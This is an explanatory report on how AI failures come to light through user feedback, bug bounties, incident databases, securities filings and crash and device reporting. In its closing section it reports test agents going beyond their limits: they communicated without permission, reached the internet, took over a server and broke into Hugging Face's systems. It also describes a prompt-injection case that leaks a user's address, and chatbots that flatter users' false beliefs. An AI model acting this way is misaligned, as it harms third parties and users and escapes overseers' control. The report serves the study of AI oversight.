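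It makes sense for developers to rely on user feedback more for finding failures than for deciding what to reward. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that the response was good, because it also comes from users who have been misled. Staff can investigate a complaint and discard it if the response was correct, but they have little reason to investigate praise.

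### Failures no button reaches

Feedback buttons help only when people use the developer's own product. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer then doesn't see the conversations or know how many there are. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should cover everyone involved in deploying a model. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Whoever released such a worm would have no reason to report it, and its victims might not know which model it used.

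Business customers can also keep developers from learning about failures. A company that builds a customer-service bot on someone else's model receives the complaints and decides which to pass on. Its contract may prevent the developer from reading the conversations. If the bot invents a refund policy, the company may blame its own instructions and rewrite them without telling the developer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations in addition to the rated ones, but they studied only consumer traffic.

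People who never used a model can't rate its responses, even though its errors can affect them. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that ChatGPT accepts feedback only from someone who has first written a prompt. In some of the Claude conversations, users who had adopted false beliefs with the chatbot's support then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of these users kept their false beliefs, so they had no reason to complain, and the people they confronted had no conversation to rate.

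## What do bug bounties and outside researchers find, and what do the rules leave unfound?

Users mostly find failures by accident, but some people look for them deliberately. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws in a company's product and report them privately. A flaw can cause the same failure many times, so one good report can prevent many failures. Software companies have long run bounties, but AI developers were slow to pay for reports of problems in their models' answers. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported in August that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' answers.

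### From discovery to payment

If a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make an OpenAI agent send a user's home address to a stranger, the researcher's report goes through six steps.

1. **Discovery.** The researcher repeats the test 20 times, and the agent leaks the address in 14 of them.
2. **Scope check.** The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers such hijacking if it works at least half the time, so this report qualifies.
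3. **Triage.** Staff try to reproduce the leak. They may pass the report to OpenAI's separate bounty for ordinary security flaws.
4. **Duplicate check.** Staff look for earlier reports of the same flaw. Anthropic, for example, pays only for the first report it receives that it can fully reproduce.
5. **Severity rating.** Staff judge how much harm the flaw could do.
6. **Payment.** The safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, and OpenAI has discretion over the amount.

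Many reports are rejected. Curl, a free program for transferring data, is ordinary software, but its founder has been unusually open about how the project handles reports. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) explains that seven experienced maintainers assess each report, which can take several days. They had received almost 600 reports in six years and quickly dismissed most of them. Only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit.

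The duplicate rule makes counts of bounty reports hard to interpret. The study of New York residents' complaints showed that repeat reports help an analyst distinguish a rare problem from one that people rarely report, but a bounty gives hunters no reason to report a flaw they know someone else has found.

### What is worth a hunter's time

A hunter who cares only about money would compare flaws by their expected gain:

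expected gain = chance of acceptance × reward − cost of the work − legal risk

Legal risk here means the cost of a possible lawsuit or lost account, multiplied by its probability. A report has to pass every check, so its chance of acceptance is the product of its chances of passing each one. The table uses invented numbers to compare the hijacked agent with a chatbot that gives worse salary advice to people with Nigerian names.

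| | Hijacked agent | Biased salary advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is in scope | 90% | 10% |
| Chance staff can reproduce it | 80% | 90% |
| Chance nobody reported it first | 50% | 90% |
| Chance staff rate it severe enough | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of acceptance | 29% | 2.4% |
| Expected payment from a $5,000 reward | $1,440 | $120 |
| Cost of the work at $40 an hour | $800 | $2,400 |
| Legal risk | $50 | $50 |
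| Expected gain | $590 | −$2,330 |

The bias takes longer to demonstrate because no single answer proves it. The hunter has to send hundreds of pairs of questions that differ only in the name. Without a change to the rules, the reward would have to exceed $100,000 before the work paid off. If the rules clearly included bias, about $10,000 would be enough.

Bug bounties are even worse at finding harms that develop slowly, because a hunter cannot show in an afternoon that a chatbot makes people dependent on it over six months. A failure that appears only in Yoruba may be easy for a Yoruba speaker to demonstrate, but few hunters are likely to speak the language, and the staff who check the report may not either.

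Companies use rewards to influence which flaws bug hunters look for. In May 2026, Google cut its payments for Chrome browser flaws, then partly reversed the cuts in October. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new focus on complex memory-safety flaws. According to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026), the base reward for memory corruption quadrupled to $2,000, and high-impact flaws can earn up to $20,000.

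Microsoft also pays more for better reports. For one class of AI flaw, which lets an attacker manipulate a model's response to a request, a well-documented report can earn $8,000 and a poor one $2,000. Low-severity flaws earn nothing. Rewarding good documentation saves Microsoft's staff time, but it probably also favours experienced hunters over people who notice a serious problem but have never written a security report.

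### What AI companies pay for

Most of the main AI bounties pay for reports of data theft and unauthorised actions, but exclude most of what a model might wrongly tell someone. Several also exclude *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. SecurityWeek describes Google's terms in *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and also reports Microsoft's rewards for its Copilot assistants.

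| Programme | Pays for | Excludes or limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways round account restrictions | Jailbreaks; breaches of content policy with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Jailbreaks that defeat a whole set of biosafety questions, up to $50,000 | Accepted applicants only |
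| Anthropic security bounty, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |
| Anthropic model safety bounty, 2024 | New jailbreaks that work across high-risk subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, up to $15,000 | Invited researchers only |
| Google AI bounty, October 2025 | Attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data, up to $20,000 | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment issues |
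| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Manipulated responses, leaks and ordinary security flaws, up to $30,000 | No reward for low severity |

If a chatbot told someone to stop taking a necessary medicine, Anthropic's security bounty would not pay for a report of it, and Google's most likely would not either. OpenAI might pay, because it considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". But a general tendency to give wrong medical answers has no such simple fix.

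OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023 when it left model safety issues out of its first bounty, saying they "are not individual, discrete bugs", according to TechTarget. This reasoning has some merit, because a company can fix a missing permission check once, but a bounty hunter could collect a hundred made-up citations from a model in a day, and paying for each would teach the developer very little. Google also thinks a bounty is the wrong format for content problems, and asks people to report them through the feedback tools in its products.

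Users rarely complain about wrong answers that please them, and the people best able to test for such answers have no financial reason to do so. Anthropic does give researchers an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety concerns, so they can at least reach someone who can investigate.

The rewards also differ greatly. OpenAI's safety bounty pays at most $7,500, so the $100,000 maximum for critical findings given in Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty* presumably refers to the company's security bounty. A hunter with the skills for both would usually earn more by looking for security flaws.

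### Secrecy and legal risk

The public often cannot learn what bounty hunters found. Anthropic's security bounty asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw without the company's written permission. OpenAI's biology programme requires a non-disclosure agreement. There is good reason to keep a working method of getting dangerous biological information secret, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how often the safeguards fail.

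Ordinary security flaws usually receive a number in CVE, a public catalogue. OpenAI assigns these numbers to security flaws that outsiders find in its products, but not to jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses. A count of OpenAI's CVE entries would therefore miss most failures in what its models say.

Researchers also need to know whether a company might sue them. Anthropic offers a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. Researchers must not keep any data they come across or test a flaw more than necessary, and Anthropic alone decides whether they acted in good faith. The promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies. A researcher who tests an agent connected to another company's email service could still break that service's terms.

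American law adds some uncertainty for people who study bias or other harmful outputs. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But the policy concerns security flaws, and may not cover a test of whether a chatbot treats Black and white applicants differently. The risk of prosecution is probably small, but it could still deter a graduate student who has no lawyer, and nobody records the tests that people decided not to run.

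### Who the hunters are

Google paid nearly $12 million to 660 researchers in 2024 for flaws of all kinds, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The average was about $18,000 each, but individual rewards can be much larger. A single Android flaw earned $605,000 in 2022, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Google began paying for flaws in AI products in 2023 and had paid just over $430,000 for them by October 2025, less than 4% of what it paid for all flaws in 2024 alone.

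One example suggests how concentrated findings can be. AISLE (2026), a security company, announced that its tool had found six vulnerabilities in curl, around the time of a release that listed a record 18. If all six belonged to that release, AISLE found a third of the vulnerabilities listed. But AISLE was advertising its product, and a single release of one program can't establish a general pattern.

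These figures don't include the hunters' languages, countries or backgrounds, but the rules limit who can take part. Anthropic bars residents of countries under US sanctions, which excludes hunters in Iran who could test answers in Persian. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for their affiliation and experience. That makes sense for a dangerous subject, but similar rules for a general safety bounty would leave out many of the people whom failures affect.

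### Twitter's bounty for bias

In 2021, Twitter paid outsiders to find harms caused by its automatic photo-cropping software, though most bounties exclude failures of this kind. Its own researchers had found that the crops favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter published the code and offered prizes of up to $3,500 for evidence of other harms. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces, altered them in small steps, and showed that the software favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entrant found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

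The contest avoided two of the obstacles in the salary example because bias was explicitly in scope and entrants could run the code as often as they liked without violating anyone's terms. But it was short and covered only one fairly simple model. A chatbot can be biased in far more ways, and its developer may limit how many questions a researcher can send.

Twitter laid off nearly all of the team behind the experiment within weeks of Elon Musk buying the company in October 2022. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team, later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that has run further bias bounties. The AI companies' programmes in the table above have not followed the example of Twitter's bounty.

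### A wider scheme for reporting flaws

Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed in 2025 that developers of general-purpose AI accept a much wider range of reports. Their scheme has three main parts:

- Researchers would use a standard report form, so that a developer could see which system failed, how to reproduce the failure and what harm it might cause.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and give a safe harbour to researchers who follow agreed rules.
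- A shared system would pass each report to every developer it might affect, because a flaw in one model often appears in others.

The form reduces the hunter's work, the broad scope makes acceptance more likely, and the safe harbour lowers the legal risk. The scheme would help most with failures that researchers already want to study. A university team with a grant to measure bias can work without a reward, but it needs permission to run the tests and someone at the company who will read the results.

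Sharing would also fill a gap. Anthropic lets bug hunters report similar flaws to other companies, but they have to find each company's channel and file the report themselves, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from doing so.

Sharing a flaw before it is fixed gives more people a chance to misuse it. That seems a decisive reason not to publish serious jailbreaks immediately, but a much weaker reason not to tell a few affected developers in confidence. A broad safe harbour might also protect people who extract dangerous information and then call it research. Limits like Anthropic's, which forbid testing a flaw more than necessary, would help, but someone would still have to judge disputed cases, preferably not always the company whose product failed.

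The most practical objection is the workload. A broader scope would bring in more reports, and AI has made reports much easier to write since the proposal appeared.

### AI-written reports

Curl began receiving "AI slop", plausible-looking reports of flaws that did not exist, early on. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July 2025 about 20% of curl's submissions were slop and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% had been genuine, according to Computer Weekly.

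The formula explains why people sent such reports. If an AI model can write one for $5, a 1% chance of a $1,000 reward is worth taking, even though 99 reports in 100 will waste the recipient's time. LWN describes how Stenberg tried to stop them. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. A ban on AI would also have blocked good reports. Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes an article saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

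Curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. Reports then became both more numerous and better.

| Period | Reports to curl | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% genuine vulnerabilities |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% genuine |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Higher than ever |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Typically accurate, but too long |

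The April figures come from Stenberg (2026), *High-Quality Chaos*, and Willison (2026) quotes the May figures. Stenberg (2026) gives the October rate in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* and judges the reports' accuracy in *ignore the slop*.

These numbers imply that reports of genuine vulnerabilities in curl rose from about one every ten weeks to about one a week. AI had made existing flaws much easier to find, and the code is very unlikely to have become ten times worse in a year. AISLE's six included the oldest security issue anyone had reported in curl.

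Stronger models are probably the main reason the reports improved, although ending payments may have helped by driving away people who sent junk in the hope of a reward. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. A change in curl's rules would not easily explain improvement at other projects.

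The improvement has not reached every programme. Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for OpenAI and others, told Computing that submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality. Google stopped accepting most reports to its open-source bounty on 1 October. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Google's statement that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Both cases involve payment, so junk may persist where it could still earn money. Nobody has tested this directly, for instance by removing rewards from a random half of similar projects.

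HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for reports of flaws in open-source software (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). Private schemes spare staff some junk reports, but they make it harder for an unknown researcher with a real finding to get attention.

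Good reports can overwhelm a small team as well. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so the change makes most of the work public.

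AI tools also find different flaws from the ones users report. In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The number confirmed was low partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability.

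Many of the 45 involved situations no user had ever run into, though such findings are not always trivial. The same scanner had earlier helped find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which could let a malicious server run code on someone else's computer. But a developer that ranked problems by the number of AI-written reports could spend weeks on combinations of settings that nobody uses, while users struggled with faults no scanner had flagged.

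## What do public incident databases and regulators' files record?

Bounty hunters usually report their findings to one company in confidence, so other developers learn little from them. Incident databases are open to everyone, and most of their entries come from the news. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Mengesha and colleagues describe how each works.

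| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Articles, legal filings and social media posts sent in by contributors | Clusters of news articles from a news-tracking platform |
| Who sorts them | Human editors | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm ("incidents") and plausible future harm ("hazards"), listed separately |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
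| Typical counting problem | Several events under one title | One event split into several entries |

### A database that depends on about a hundred readers

The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. Of these, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to come across in articles, although some use keyword alerts or translation software to find more.

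The database therefore reflects what a fairly small group of people happen to read. If one busy contributor became interested in deepfake scams, or stopped volunteering, the number of recorded incidents could change noticeably even if AI systems behaved the same as before.

Some cases enter incident databases years after the events. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database listed a new case about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife. Local news had reported his arrest in October 2022. Another new entry concerned a knife attack on three small boys in Zürich in October 2024. The attack was reported at once, but ChatGPT's alleged role in planning it came out in the indictment, shortly before the trial in September 2026.

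### A monitor that counts some events several times

The OECD monitor's software groups articles about the same event and classifies the event as an incident, a hazard or neither. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may count a follow-up published two weeks after the first report as a new event. Articles about AI incidents often appear months or years afterwards, so this double counting is probably common. The software also picks up trend stories that describe no particular event.

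Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The monitor returned 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and trend stories, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database returned only 12 matches, but six were individual cases. The other six were three safety tests and three general accounts, such as a warning from a professional association. The monitor had over six times as many matches but half as many individual cases. (The researchers had filtered its entries more narrowly beforehand, so the comparison is rough.)

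The six cases are a tiny part of what happened. Using figures from OpenAI, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots gave such responses in about 4 million conversations in the United States in 2025. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Most of these conversations probably led to no injury that anyone could report, but the databases would have missed nearly all of them whether or not they did.

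The databases also give developers little guidance on which responses to a failure work. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from these two databases and a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and used one news article to represent each entry. They could classify the response in 6,893 entries. More than three-quarters of those mentioned at least one response, such as a lawsuit, a restriction on the product or a denial, that an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover. But an article may report that a company promised a fix without establishing whether the company made the fix or whether it helped.

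### Which harms are likely to get in

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral has a high chance of reaching a database, while slow, diffuse harm has a low one. A fatal crash involving a driverless car also has a high chance, because a regulator will investigate and reporters will follow the case. Harm that someone has noticed and recorded has a moderate chance if it is hard to attribute or slow to come out. Examples include bias cases that go through the courts, incidents that appear only in academic surveys, and terrorism cases that governments keep quiet for security reasons.

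This ranking is a judgement, but the records of harm to children are consistent with it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Sexualised depiction and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total, while addiction and compulsive use account for 79.

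A fake nude image can bring in parents, a school and the police within days, and any of them may speak to a reporter. Compulsive chatbot use rarely produces an event to report as it grows, so its lower incident count does not show that it is the smaller problem.

### Whose account is missing

None of the 1,331 records is a child's own account. Each came through an adult, whose purpose affects what the record contains. A lawyer filing a lawsuit describes harm that a court can compensate, and a journalist needs an event to report. In 112 cases, the researchers could not tell from the available reports what kind of harm an individual child had suffered.

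One record concerns a 14-year-old boy who had a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot for several months before he died by suicide. The researchers classified the harm by its outcome, as loss of life. If he had lived, his months of growing attachment would probably have gone unrecorded, although a developer would need to know about that stage to intervene.

AI systems can also harm children who have never used them. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make nude images of female classmates from ordinary photographs. An incident database is one of the few places where their case could appear, but the entry describes what reporters learned about the images and doesn't include the girls' own accounts of the harm.

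The researchers did not classify the records by the kind of intermediary that produced them, so their data cannot show whether courts, schools or newspapers reveal more of these cases. They found no mandatory channel for reporting AI incidents involving children. They propose standard fields for such reports, including the child's age band and whether the child had used the system. Those fields would make cases like Almendralejo easier to find, but an adult would still usually fill them in.

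### Why more recorded incidents do not mean more dangerous AI

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. That is a rise of 55%. The OECD monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026.

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails and how likely a failure is to be reported, and at least use grew quickly. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and reported the same share of failures, a 55% rise in records would mean that the failure rate had fallen by 22%. If they used it three times as much, the failure rate would have fallen by almost half.

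The chance that an incident gets reported may have changed too. Newspapers that have covered one chatbot lawsuit are more likely to notice the next, and new contributors may have joined the database. Both would raise the count even if AI systems failed no more often. But contributors have had less time to find incidents from 2025 than from 2024, so later additions could widen the gap between the two years beyond 55%.

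The self-harm example shows how much records can differ from estimates of what happened. Matches in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful or inadequate responses rose only about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which users sought this kind of help tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. On those figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses grew. The estimates are uncertain, and the probability of this conclusion in the researchers' own model is only 59%, but the probability that risk per conversation rose is just 10%.

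One entry may also describe a single death and another a pattern that affects thousands of people, so an annual count of entries cannot show whether harm went up or down. Mengesha and colleagues used software to estimate that the 12 matches for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all of them from two general accounts.

The rise from 233 to 362 still gives editors more cases to study, and it would be surprising if total harm had fallen while use grew so fast. But a developer can't use it to determine whether the latest models fail more often than the previous ones.

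### What companies tell investors

Companies know more about their own failures than journalists do, and American securities law requires those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose "material" risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these disclosures cover the harms recorded in incident databases.

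Researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor, after merging duplicates and screening the OECD entries for actual harm. They then collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents, and the passages about AI in the filings, into 24 types of risk. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the models' labels closely matched a human coder's.

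For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it disclosed the risk or the incident afterwards.

| Type of risk disclosed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

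The overall split combines kinds of harm with very different disclosure rates. Companies disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and security flaws. They disclosed the risk types of only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, meaning disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power.

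| Kind of harm | Matched incidents | Never disclosed | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 33% | From 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26 |
| Discrimination and toxic content that affect groups | 203 | 60% | From 85% before 2024 to 3% since |
| Social system harms | 169 | 98% | From 99% before 2024 to 96% since |

The researchers matched incidents to filings by type of risk, so a match does not mean that the company reported the incident itself. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. This incident counts as disclosed because Alphabet, Google's parent company, had mentioned the same type of risk in its filings, although it did not describe what happened to the student. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings, so the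 incident counts as never disclosed.

The method is lenient to companies, so the researchers treat their finding that half of incidents have a match as an upper limit. Even if a mention of any AI harm counted as a match, 26% of incidents would still have no match.

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. To measure this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance alone, 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms would have had a prior disclosure. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. Companies were thus only somewhat better than chance at warning of system failures, and they warned of social system harms far less often than chance would predict.

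Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose data leaks can sue or complain to a regulator, whereas damage to a country's news media rarely gives any one person a claim. The pattern fits that explanation, but the study did not measure costs, so some companies may have had costs they did not disclose. Company size also matters. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of 72, perhaps because one AI failure makes little difference to investors in such a large company.

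Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). After another 23 incidents, they revised a passage to mention the technology, product or harm involved. When a filing had covered an incident in advance, the company usually left the relevant passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about the risk.

### Incidents that no filing could cover

The 1,901 matched incidents are a minority of those in the databases. Another 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC, and 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but it was outside the sample because it was privately held. TikTok, Anthropic and X were also outside the sample. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the results describe a few very large firms better than they describe the industry.

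Deliberate misuse also falls, from 43% of all the incidents to 8% of the matched ones, often because the records name no company. If a criminal clones someone's voice to demand money, the victim may never find out which company's software made the recording.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) applied a stricter test by searching company reports for the incident itself. Of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, they linked 307 to one of 21 companies listed in the United States. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident.

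| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| Only general language about the technology or type of harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows and found no disclosure that their search had missed.

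Most of the disclosed incidents had already cost the company money or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment connected with its driverless-car company, Cruise. None of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error, or the 70 about misinformation or other content, appeared in a filing.

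Neither study found that a company had broken the law. An incident can seriously harm people and still be immaterial to investors. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search earnings calls, press releases or company websites. The two studies use many of the same incidents, so the second does not fully confirm the first. Still, together they make it fairly clear that a developer can't use securities filings to learn how other companies' systems fail.

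Companies rarely submit their own accounts to the databases. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database and had expected companies and governments to contribute to it, blames legal liability in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. A frank internal account of how a product hurt someone could help the injured person's lawyers, who may be able to obtain it through the courts. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor notes that companies still collect complaints and bug reports but don't call them incidents.

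This explanation fits the few cases that Chincholikar and Chawla found, because silence protects a company much less once it is in court or has written off hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Car makers can report only the crashes they know about

Mandatory reporting leaves companies less discretion, but they can still report only the incidents they know about. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. IIHS (2026), a safety institute funded by insurers, calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

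NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers two kinds of system. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, are meant to do all the driving. Driver-assistance systems control steering and speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. The order covers a crash only if one of these systems was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

Companies must report a crash involving driver assistance if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, they must also report crashes that caused enough property damage or left a vehicle needing a tow. A robotaxi that dents a parked van could therefore appear in the file, while a private car using driver assistance that did the same would not. Comparing the two totals would make robotaxis look worse than they are.

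Companies differ even more in what they know about crashes. Automated vehicles usually record a lot of data and send it to the company. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some can record or transmit very little. Their makers may hear about a crash only if the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a maker with good data links may report more crashes than one without them because it learns of more.

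Suppose two makers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data from its cars and learns of 95. The other relies on its customers and learns of 20. Both obey the rule, but the first appears almost five times as dangerous. If the second maker installed better data links, its record would look worse, which gives it a reason not to. NHTSA does not accuse any maker of avoiding data for this reason.

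Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so the published counts do not account for exposure. Even if the counts were adjusted for distance, the two makers in the example would still look very different, because the distortion comes from how many crashes each one detects.

Espeland (2026), in a presentation for NHTSA, analysed 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been on. Espeland describes the crashes and explicitly makes no claims about safety. The series is difficult to continue because NHTSA changed its reporting rules on 16 June 2025. It introduced a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes of automated vehicles, and it now generally requires only one company to report a crash that several might have reported before. Either change could lower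 the number of reports even if the number of crashes stays the same.

The file also omits details that other developers would want, because a company can ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without them, an engineer at another company may learn that a car hit a cyclist at a junction but not why.

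Despite these faults, the file has an important advantage over a news-based database. A company must report a qualifying crash once it receives notice of it, even if no journalist is interested and the company disputes what happened. The reports can also lead NHTSA to investigate a defect.

### Medical devices can fail without anyone noticing

Medical devices that use AI fall under older reporting rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, along with malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA has long cautioned that these reports cannot show how often a device fails, because many problems go unreported, some reports are wrong or incomplete, and the file does not record how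 often people use each device.

These rules work best when a device visibly breaks. If an infusion pump stops, an alarm sounds and a nurse knows which machine failed. But if software marks a chest scan as clear and the radiologist agrees, nothing seems to have gone wrong. A tumour may be found a year later, and the doctor may reasonably conclude that it was too small to see at the time. The FDA would learn of the error only if someone went back to the old scan, checked how the software had marked it, and decided that the software had contributed to the delay.

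Even then, the hospital might not regard the error as a malfunction. A product that detects 90% of tumours misses one in ten when it works as advertised, so a single miss is weak evidence of a fault. To discover that the software had begun to miss two in ten, or that it missed more tumours in women than in men, a hospital or manufacturer would have to compare many scans with later diagnoses. A file of individual reports would probably contain many crashes, frozen screens and lost images, but few of the wrong answers that matter most to patients.

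## When do AI companies and their staff report failures found inside the company?

Unlike car makers that never hear of some crashes, AI companies can keep transcripts of what their models did in tests and search them months later for failures that nobody noticed at the time. In 2026, such searches found several cases in which *agents* (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) went outside a test and acted on real systems.

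### Hugging Face and the searches that followed

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's technical report traces the first signs to around 26 May, when an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with others on an internal server, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July. Responders found that agents had taken control of it and shut it down, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 13 July agents had found another way out and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the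 test.

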